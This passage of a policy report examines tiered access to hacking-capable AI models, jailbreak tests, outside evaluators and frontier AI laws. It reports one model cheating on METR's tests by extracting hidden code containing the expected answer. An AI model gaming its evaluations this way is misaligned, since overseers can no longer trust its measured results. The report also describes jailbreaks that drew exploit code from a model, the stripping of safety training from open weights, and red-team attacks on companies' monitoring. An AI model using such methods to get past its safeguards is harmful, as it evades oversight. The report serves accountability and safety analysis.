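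The June release introduced the arrangement Anthropic still uses. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners access to Mythos with the hacking safeguards removed.

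The classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus because it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. Even so, more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to Opus. Most customers therefore got the new model's full ability, which they would not have had if Anthropic had withheld the model.

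The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through separate verification programmes.

### One request at each level of access

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital finds a possible flaw in the software that stores patient records, and asks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a working exploit for a test copy. The exploit would show whether the flaw is serious enough to justify taking the system offline for repairs, but it would be just as useful to someone planning to hold the records to ransom.

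The engineer can use an ordinary account to ask Astra to review the code and help write a fix, but Astra's standard safeguards should block the exploit. If OpenAI has assessed the account as higher risk, Astra also refuses a wider range of less dangerous requests.

The engineer could then apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access in April, it hoped to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Botcrawl. Daybreak Blue is the tier open to individuals. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers how applicants intend to use the access and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

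With Blue, the engineer would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, when analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Astra would behave as before. OpenAI said on 1 September that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities first and that access through Blue would follow, but Blue customers were still waiting in November.

To get the exploit, the hospital itself would have to apply for Daybreak Red, which is for approved organisations that do penetration testing (authorised attacks on their own systems) or develop exploits. After approval, an administrator switches Red on for a particular project, and the engineer enables it for the request. Astra is then less likely to refuse, though some safeguards remain. The hospital may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test, and it cannot share its access. Using GPT-6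 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

Anthropic divides access differently. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, and *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), lists them as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, with fewer blocks and stricter checks at each higher tier. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, but only organisations can get Red Team Access, which penetration testing requires. So the engineer might get Anthropic's strongest model by applying alone, but would still need the hospital's help to get the exploit.

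Both companies have tightened sign-in rules, because someone who steals an account can do everything its vetted owner could. By 15 December, Defense Access members must adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop using API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to log in. Identity checks can't establish what an applicant who seems honest will do with an exploit, so the companies also need to monitor what approved users do with the models.

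### How well the filters hold

Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial requests for hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), and an over 99% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters that back up the refusals should make the chance of getting usable help much lower.

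The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models somewhat. OpenAI says in the system card that it designed the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat those models, so they do badly. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

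Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The safeguards may therefore have looked stronger than they were because few people had attacked them for long. Filters also protect only the access routes where the company has switched them on, as Anthropic learned from its contractors' rating platforms.

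Fable's first publicised failure came within days, when Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the US government to force the model's withdrawal on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

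That episode led Anthropic to propose grading jailbreaks by four criteria: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. With such a scale, a company or government could respond immediately to a serious jailbreak without treating every bypass as an emergency.

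### What filters block by mistake

Filters cause many false alarms partly because companies design them to. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. With this "safety margin", a small jailbreak may unlock only harmless help. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

Even an accurate filter would raise mostly false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 in a million sessions are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly interrupts 4% of the others. It stops 99 malicious sessions and interrupts almost 40,000 honest ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 99 could have done and on what happens to the honest users. Getting an answer from a slightly weaker model may do them little harm, but being blocked from repairing a system during an attack could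 do them a great deal.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. A false alarm can pause or stop a long-running task, even one with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.

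Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from safeguards against hacking than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sends requests for exploits, penetration testing and searches of compiled programs to its Opus models.

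Customers may also lose some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. A bank or hospital with strict confidentiality rules might decide not to use the models at all for that reason. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, and exempted eligible customers from retention until that system was ready.

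### How long the restriction buys

A restriction stops protecting people once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview on one test, AISI's The Last Ones, in only about three months.

Three months probably underestimates the full gap, because Kimi K3 succeeded less often than Mythos Preview and its success doesn't show that an open-weight model could finish the much harder Zero Energy range. Each stronger model also starts a new interval before open-weight models match it.

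Developers can't restore these protections once a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing. They conclude that tests of the original model reveal little about the altered versions people will use. They would keep frontier weights private but favour open weights for less capable models, because people can run such models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and audit them without depending on a few companies.

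Distillation can shorten the interval even if nobody steals the weights. A competitor can collect a restricted model's answers through thousands of fake accounts, train its own model on them and release that model without safeguards. With Fable 5.1, new developer accounts cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's recorded thinking, which closes off one known distillation method.

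Falling prices also make more victims worth attacking. An attacker who expected to make $300 from a target like Zero Energy would lose money at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 but profit at GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. Small organisations, which were once hardly worth a skilled hacker's time, could become worthwhile targets even if models stopped getting better at hacking.

### Repairing software before attackers catch up

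The case for restricting access is strongest if defenders use the time it gives them to fix vulnerabilities. Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Firefox's millions of users benefit from these repairs without needing access to the model.

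After a flaw is found, it still has to be patched, and users have to install the patch. Suppose a partner finds a serious flaw four weeks into the programme. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. That puts publication more than twelve weeks after the start of the programme, which is about as long as the gap between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 on The Last Ones.

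Many flaws take longer because they have to wait for a person to examine them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. By 22 May the results were:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
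| Reported to the software's maintainers (including some without a full check) | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only about 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow and thought it had failed to count some flaws that maintainers had fixed quietly. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked it to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. Giving the model to more people would have added to the backlog unless some of them also helped fix the flaws.

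Companies can repair their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing software, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already available to the public. This is encouraging for repair, but it weakens the case that defenders always need the most restricted model. Many may benefit more from a publicly available model and staff with time to use it. Experts cited by Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* said repair was still the main bottleneck after the October expansion.

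### Who gains and who loses

Restricting access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that both companies, which were considering selling shares to the public, could profit from selective access. This commercial motive gives them a reason to favour large customers when they decide whom to trust, though it doesn't make the capabilities any less dangerous.

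A more immediate complaint from smaller defenders is that they are left out. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had about 200 partners, at most one in a thousand of those who would need the tools. Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect is sensible for shared software, but it leaves out a local hospital with its own old and vulnerable system.

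The companies' main reply is that smaller defenders can benefit without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a patch or a security alert, so the customer can't ask for an exploit. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which security firms use the restricted models for their customers.

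This works well for a hospital with no security staff, which can do more with a finished patch than with a powerful model, but it does less to address the concern about power. OpenAI's named partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and a small security firm without approval has to compete against them with a weaker tool. Independent researchers, who often examine software that nobody pays to protect, also need to direct the model themselves.

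Defenders outside the United States may have to wait longer. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5.2 for US public-sector security teams. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more foreign partners. Until a foreign hospital is admitted, it may have to defend itself against the same attackers with a weaker model than an American hospital uses.

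Toh and Jain propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body, instead of the companies, set the tiers of access and the evidence needed for each. Public criteria and a right of appeal could reduce commercial favouritism. But governments have their own interests, and a dispute in December 2026 showed how those interests could affect what the public learns.

### The dispute over cryptographic findings

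OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

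The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The problem of a limited head start is harder here than with model access, because a company can monitor a model's users and cut them off, but nobody can make a person forget how an attack works. Repairs may also take years, since banks, phone makers and governments would all have to replace the affected methods.

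Secrecy could still prevent harm during those repairs, provided that the people who design and maintain encryption know what to repair. But the National Security Agency could benefit from a weakness that stays secret, because it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. If other developers are only months behind, the companies may need to brief independent cryptographers, including some the agency did not choose, well before publishing anything.

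## Checks by outsiders: independent testing and audits of the frameworks

In most cases so far, the company that wanted to release a model also judged whether it was safe enough to release. Outsiders can check that judgement by testing the model, reviewing the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, or auditing whether the company followed its own rules.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms, which shows why one kind of check can't replace another. A tester attacking the filters through the public product would have found them on. Someone reviewing the February risk report would have found no mention of the platforms in its argument. An auditor who listed every way of reaching the models and checked the settings on each could have found the gap.

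| | Testing a model | Reviewing a risk argument | Auditing compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model, ideally without refusals and with its written reasoning | The unredacted argument, the evidence for it and answers to questions | Logs, settings, records of decisions and interviews with staff |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, donors or the company, which usually supplies free use of the model | Mostly donors so far | No settled arrangement |
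| Who may publish | The tester, sometimes only with the company's approval | The reviewer, after the company's redactions | Depends on the contract or the law |
| Who can act on the result | The company | The company's executives and board | The company, or a regulator where the law provides for one |

### Testing a finished model

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed its outside testers as the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

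Public funding makes the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, financially independent of AI companies, but they still need a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are easier to test because the institutes can download them.

Outside testers can run out of time even when a developer cooperates, and if they can't delay the release, they can only limit what they claim. AISI ran out of time with GPT-6 Astra, so it could report that the model had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether the model could evade monitors during realistic work, which mattered more for judging OpenAI's safeguards.

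Contracts can also restrict what testers publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had good access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and a version it called "railfree". The main obstacle to measurement was that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR disclosed this, but readers have to trust that the approval process removed nothing important.

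*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, because more time with the finished model would not be enough. It points out that the Hugging Face breach happened long before any release, so nobody testing a final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work, but the breach is strong evidence for it.

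### Reviewing a company's argument

To judge whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion, a reviewer needs to see what the company left out of the public version of its report. Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR then extended this kind of work to four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

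METR had no formal power when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but its review made criticism of the report public and gave Anthropic a chance to answer. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research. METR then published an updated review that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, alongside the original so that readers could compare them. However, a company can fix its argument in response to such criticism without changing how it handles its models.

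METR had no more power over the August report. It thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, but under Anthropic's policy the company's own judgment prevails. The policy requires a full external review only in narrow circumstances, so METR did this work by agreement.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can require redactions only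 in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In METR's November assessment of research speed, which had begun in August, Anthropic had a broader right to redact and could remove *any* non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

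METR estimated a speed-up of about two but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and the redactions left readers unable to narrow that range. But in the four-company pilot, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A likely reason for the difference is that a company's rate of progress, and the methods behind it, are valuable to competitors. Whether the narrower terms will help depends on whether evidence about these falls into one of the protected categories.

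Anthropic also narrowed the assessment midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it couldn't verify that division in its published report.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR was not paid for its work at Anthropic, but it acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering.

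Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

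METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. The objection about staffing is harder to dismiss, because the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. Six people can do more, but they also have more to cover.

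The most serious problem is that companies can revoke evaluators' access. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away because it dislikes their findings. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism without being asked, and outsiders couldn't tell.

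Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. But if the company chooses all of its evaluators, it can still pick those it expects to reach favourable conclusions.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists a separate assignment for each of four organisations.

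| Assessor | Question | Access | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert control over themselves or their successors, and would anyone detect it? | Six staff for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Embedded researchers, using Goodfire's own tools for examining models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
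| METR | Did misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run escape its tests and monitors? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No published results on internal-only models |

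The terms specify what the assessors may publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. Under the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

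Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo Research can report it, subject to redaction. If no record exists, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to report it. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also makes undocumented lapses harder to publish.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it published in September include time to fix problems before the findings become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but much harder to justify for evidence that a company broke a promise, because publishing that evidence doesn't help attackers.

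Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its assessment most fully. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may request redactions of non-public information. It covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

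The most troubling term bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even if it found one as dangerous as the model behind the Hugging Face breach. The unredacted report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise disputes with that committee directly. The committee might be able to act on the finding, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

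Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it offers outsiders less assurance than a report written for them.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Transluce supports this criticism by describing its own access as "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. That pledge remains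 unmet, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

### Checking whether a company kept its rules

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", which would make them auditors as well as reviewers. METR's November reports cover the speed of research and the quality of a risk argument, and are not an audit of the whole framework.

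METR has come closer by attacking the companies' internal safeguards. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its working systems. An auditor would have to verify those repairs, which METR has not done, according to Bot Mutiny.

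Without such audits, much of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the companies' own disclosures, such as Anthropic's admissions about a late round of tests and the unfiltered contractor platforms. Those disclosures deserve credit, but counting them is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that admits to five lapses may be more careful than one that admits to none.

An audit could help to distinguish a company that has few safety lapses from one that discloses few of them. Suppose an auditor examines a random sample of a company's safety decisions and finds ten lapses, four of which the company had already disclosed. That would suggest the company discloses about 40% of its lapses, although a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The auditor would have to choose the sample, because the company could leave out its worst decisions.

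### Scoring the frameworks

Anyone can assess a published framework without the company's permission. In the most detailed such study, from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, so that others could check their judgements.

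Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of the twelve on every criterion. If the highest scores were 75% for naming a risk officer and 50% for internal audits, the imaginary company would get both.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
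| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying promises competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which fits the difficulty of estimating how much danger a model adds. Measures against losing control of a model were also weak across the industry, and companies mostly described research they planned to do.

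The scores are based on demanding criteria, which come largely from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Under these criteria, a young industry is held to the standards of industries with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for this reason, so comparing companies with each other is more informative than looking at how far each falls below 100%.

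A framework's score doesn't measure how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what it has written down, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company's practice can be weaker or stronger than its framework suggests. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework while its contractor platforms ran without filters. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra on suspicion alone, though its framework did not require it to.

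Stelling and colleagues still see several uses for the scores. One company's commitment is evidence against a competitor's claim that such a commitment is impractical, and companies can learn from detailed criticism what to change. Public comparisons may pressure companies that care about their reputation with recruits and regulators. Regulators and investors can use the results to find commitments that are too vague to enforce.

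Scores can also reveal weakened commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification, which outsiders can easily miss when a company publishes no record of its changes. The study covers the frameworks of 2025, and two months after it, Anthropic replaced the version that had scored highest. Scoring the new version against the same 65 criteria would show how far its added reporting compensates, on paper, for the loss of the promise to pause, but only an auditor with access to the company could establish whether its conduct had changed.

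## Laws that require frameworks, testing and reporting

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework faced criticism but no legal penalty. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, the state can fine large developers that don't follow their published frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. GovAI notes that all three laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

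According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details, particularly in its safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance with the Act another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

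The table compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The text of SB 53 is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the amended RAISE Act is from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Same as California |
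| Companies covered | Any size | Main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Severe risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Framework | Required by the Code; the AI Office gets an unredacted copy | Company must publish and follow its own | Same, described "in detail" |
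| Tests | Required by the Act; the Code sets standards for them | No set tests; company must publish summaries of its risk assessments | Same as California |
| Outside review | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Not required; company must disclose how far it used outsiders | Same as California |
| Incident deadlines | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
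| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU can fine a company with $50 billion in annual sales up to $1.5 billion, while California can fine it up to $1 million per violation.

The compute thresholds could matter more than the fines. Anthropic's chief architect has said most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they may not count as frontier models in either state. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model.

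### How the laws define severe risk

The state laws set a far lower threshold for catastrophic harm than the companies' own policies do. OpenAI's policy covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's threshold is higher still. A company complying with SB 53 therefore has to plan for disasters that its voluntary policy may not cover.

The state definition is also narrower because it covers only harm that arises in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. An attack on a hospital would probably fall outside this definition if a criminal used a model to carry it out and supervised the model throughout. Yet help for unskilled attackers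 is one of the two core cybersecurity thresholds in the companies' frameworks.

The state laws also settle part of the argument about marginal risk. They exclude information that people can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing. The Code allows a signatory to do less testing if its model is no more dangerous than a reference model, but the signatory must know the reference model in detail, which generally rules out a competitor's closed model.

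The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale, but it sets no threshold for deaths or damage. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The EU definition can cover harms that the state laws miss, but companies will find it harder to predict what a regulator will consider systemic.

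None of the three laws specifies how likely a disaster must be for the risk to be unacceptable. The state laws refer only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. The Code requires signatories to estimate probability and severity, but they may use a word such as "moderate".

### A company's own rules or an outside standard

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from models the company uses internally. But the company sets its own thresholds and decides how strong its safeguards must be.

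Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and finishes a round a week late, while another promises to test "when appropriate" and does so once a year. The first has broken its framework and could be fined, although it tests four times as often. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so it might be small for a short delay, but a cautious lawyer would still advise vaguer wording.

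A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic could therefore drop its general promise to pause in February 2026 without breaking SB 53. But a company must follow any rule that remains in its published framework. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a company made them reasonably and in good faith.

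Lawmakers in both states had first passed stricter bills. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's governor vetoed one, SB 1047, in 2024. The original RAISE Act prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). This was an outside standard, because a company could have followed its own framework perfectly and still broken the law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and lawmakers agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Hochul had a point, since a company can't easily tell in advance which risks a court would find unacceptable. But the amendment removed the standard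 instead of making it more specific.

New York kept some additional powers. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules. Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, renew it every two years and help pay for the office's work. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act does not give the office a stated power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

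### What the EU Code adds

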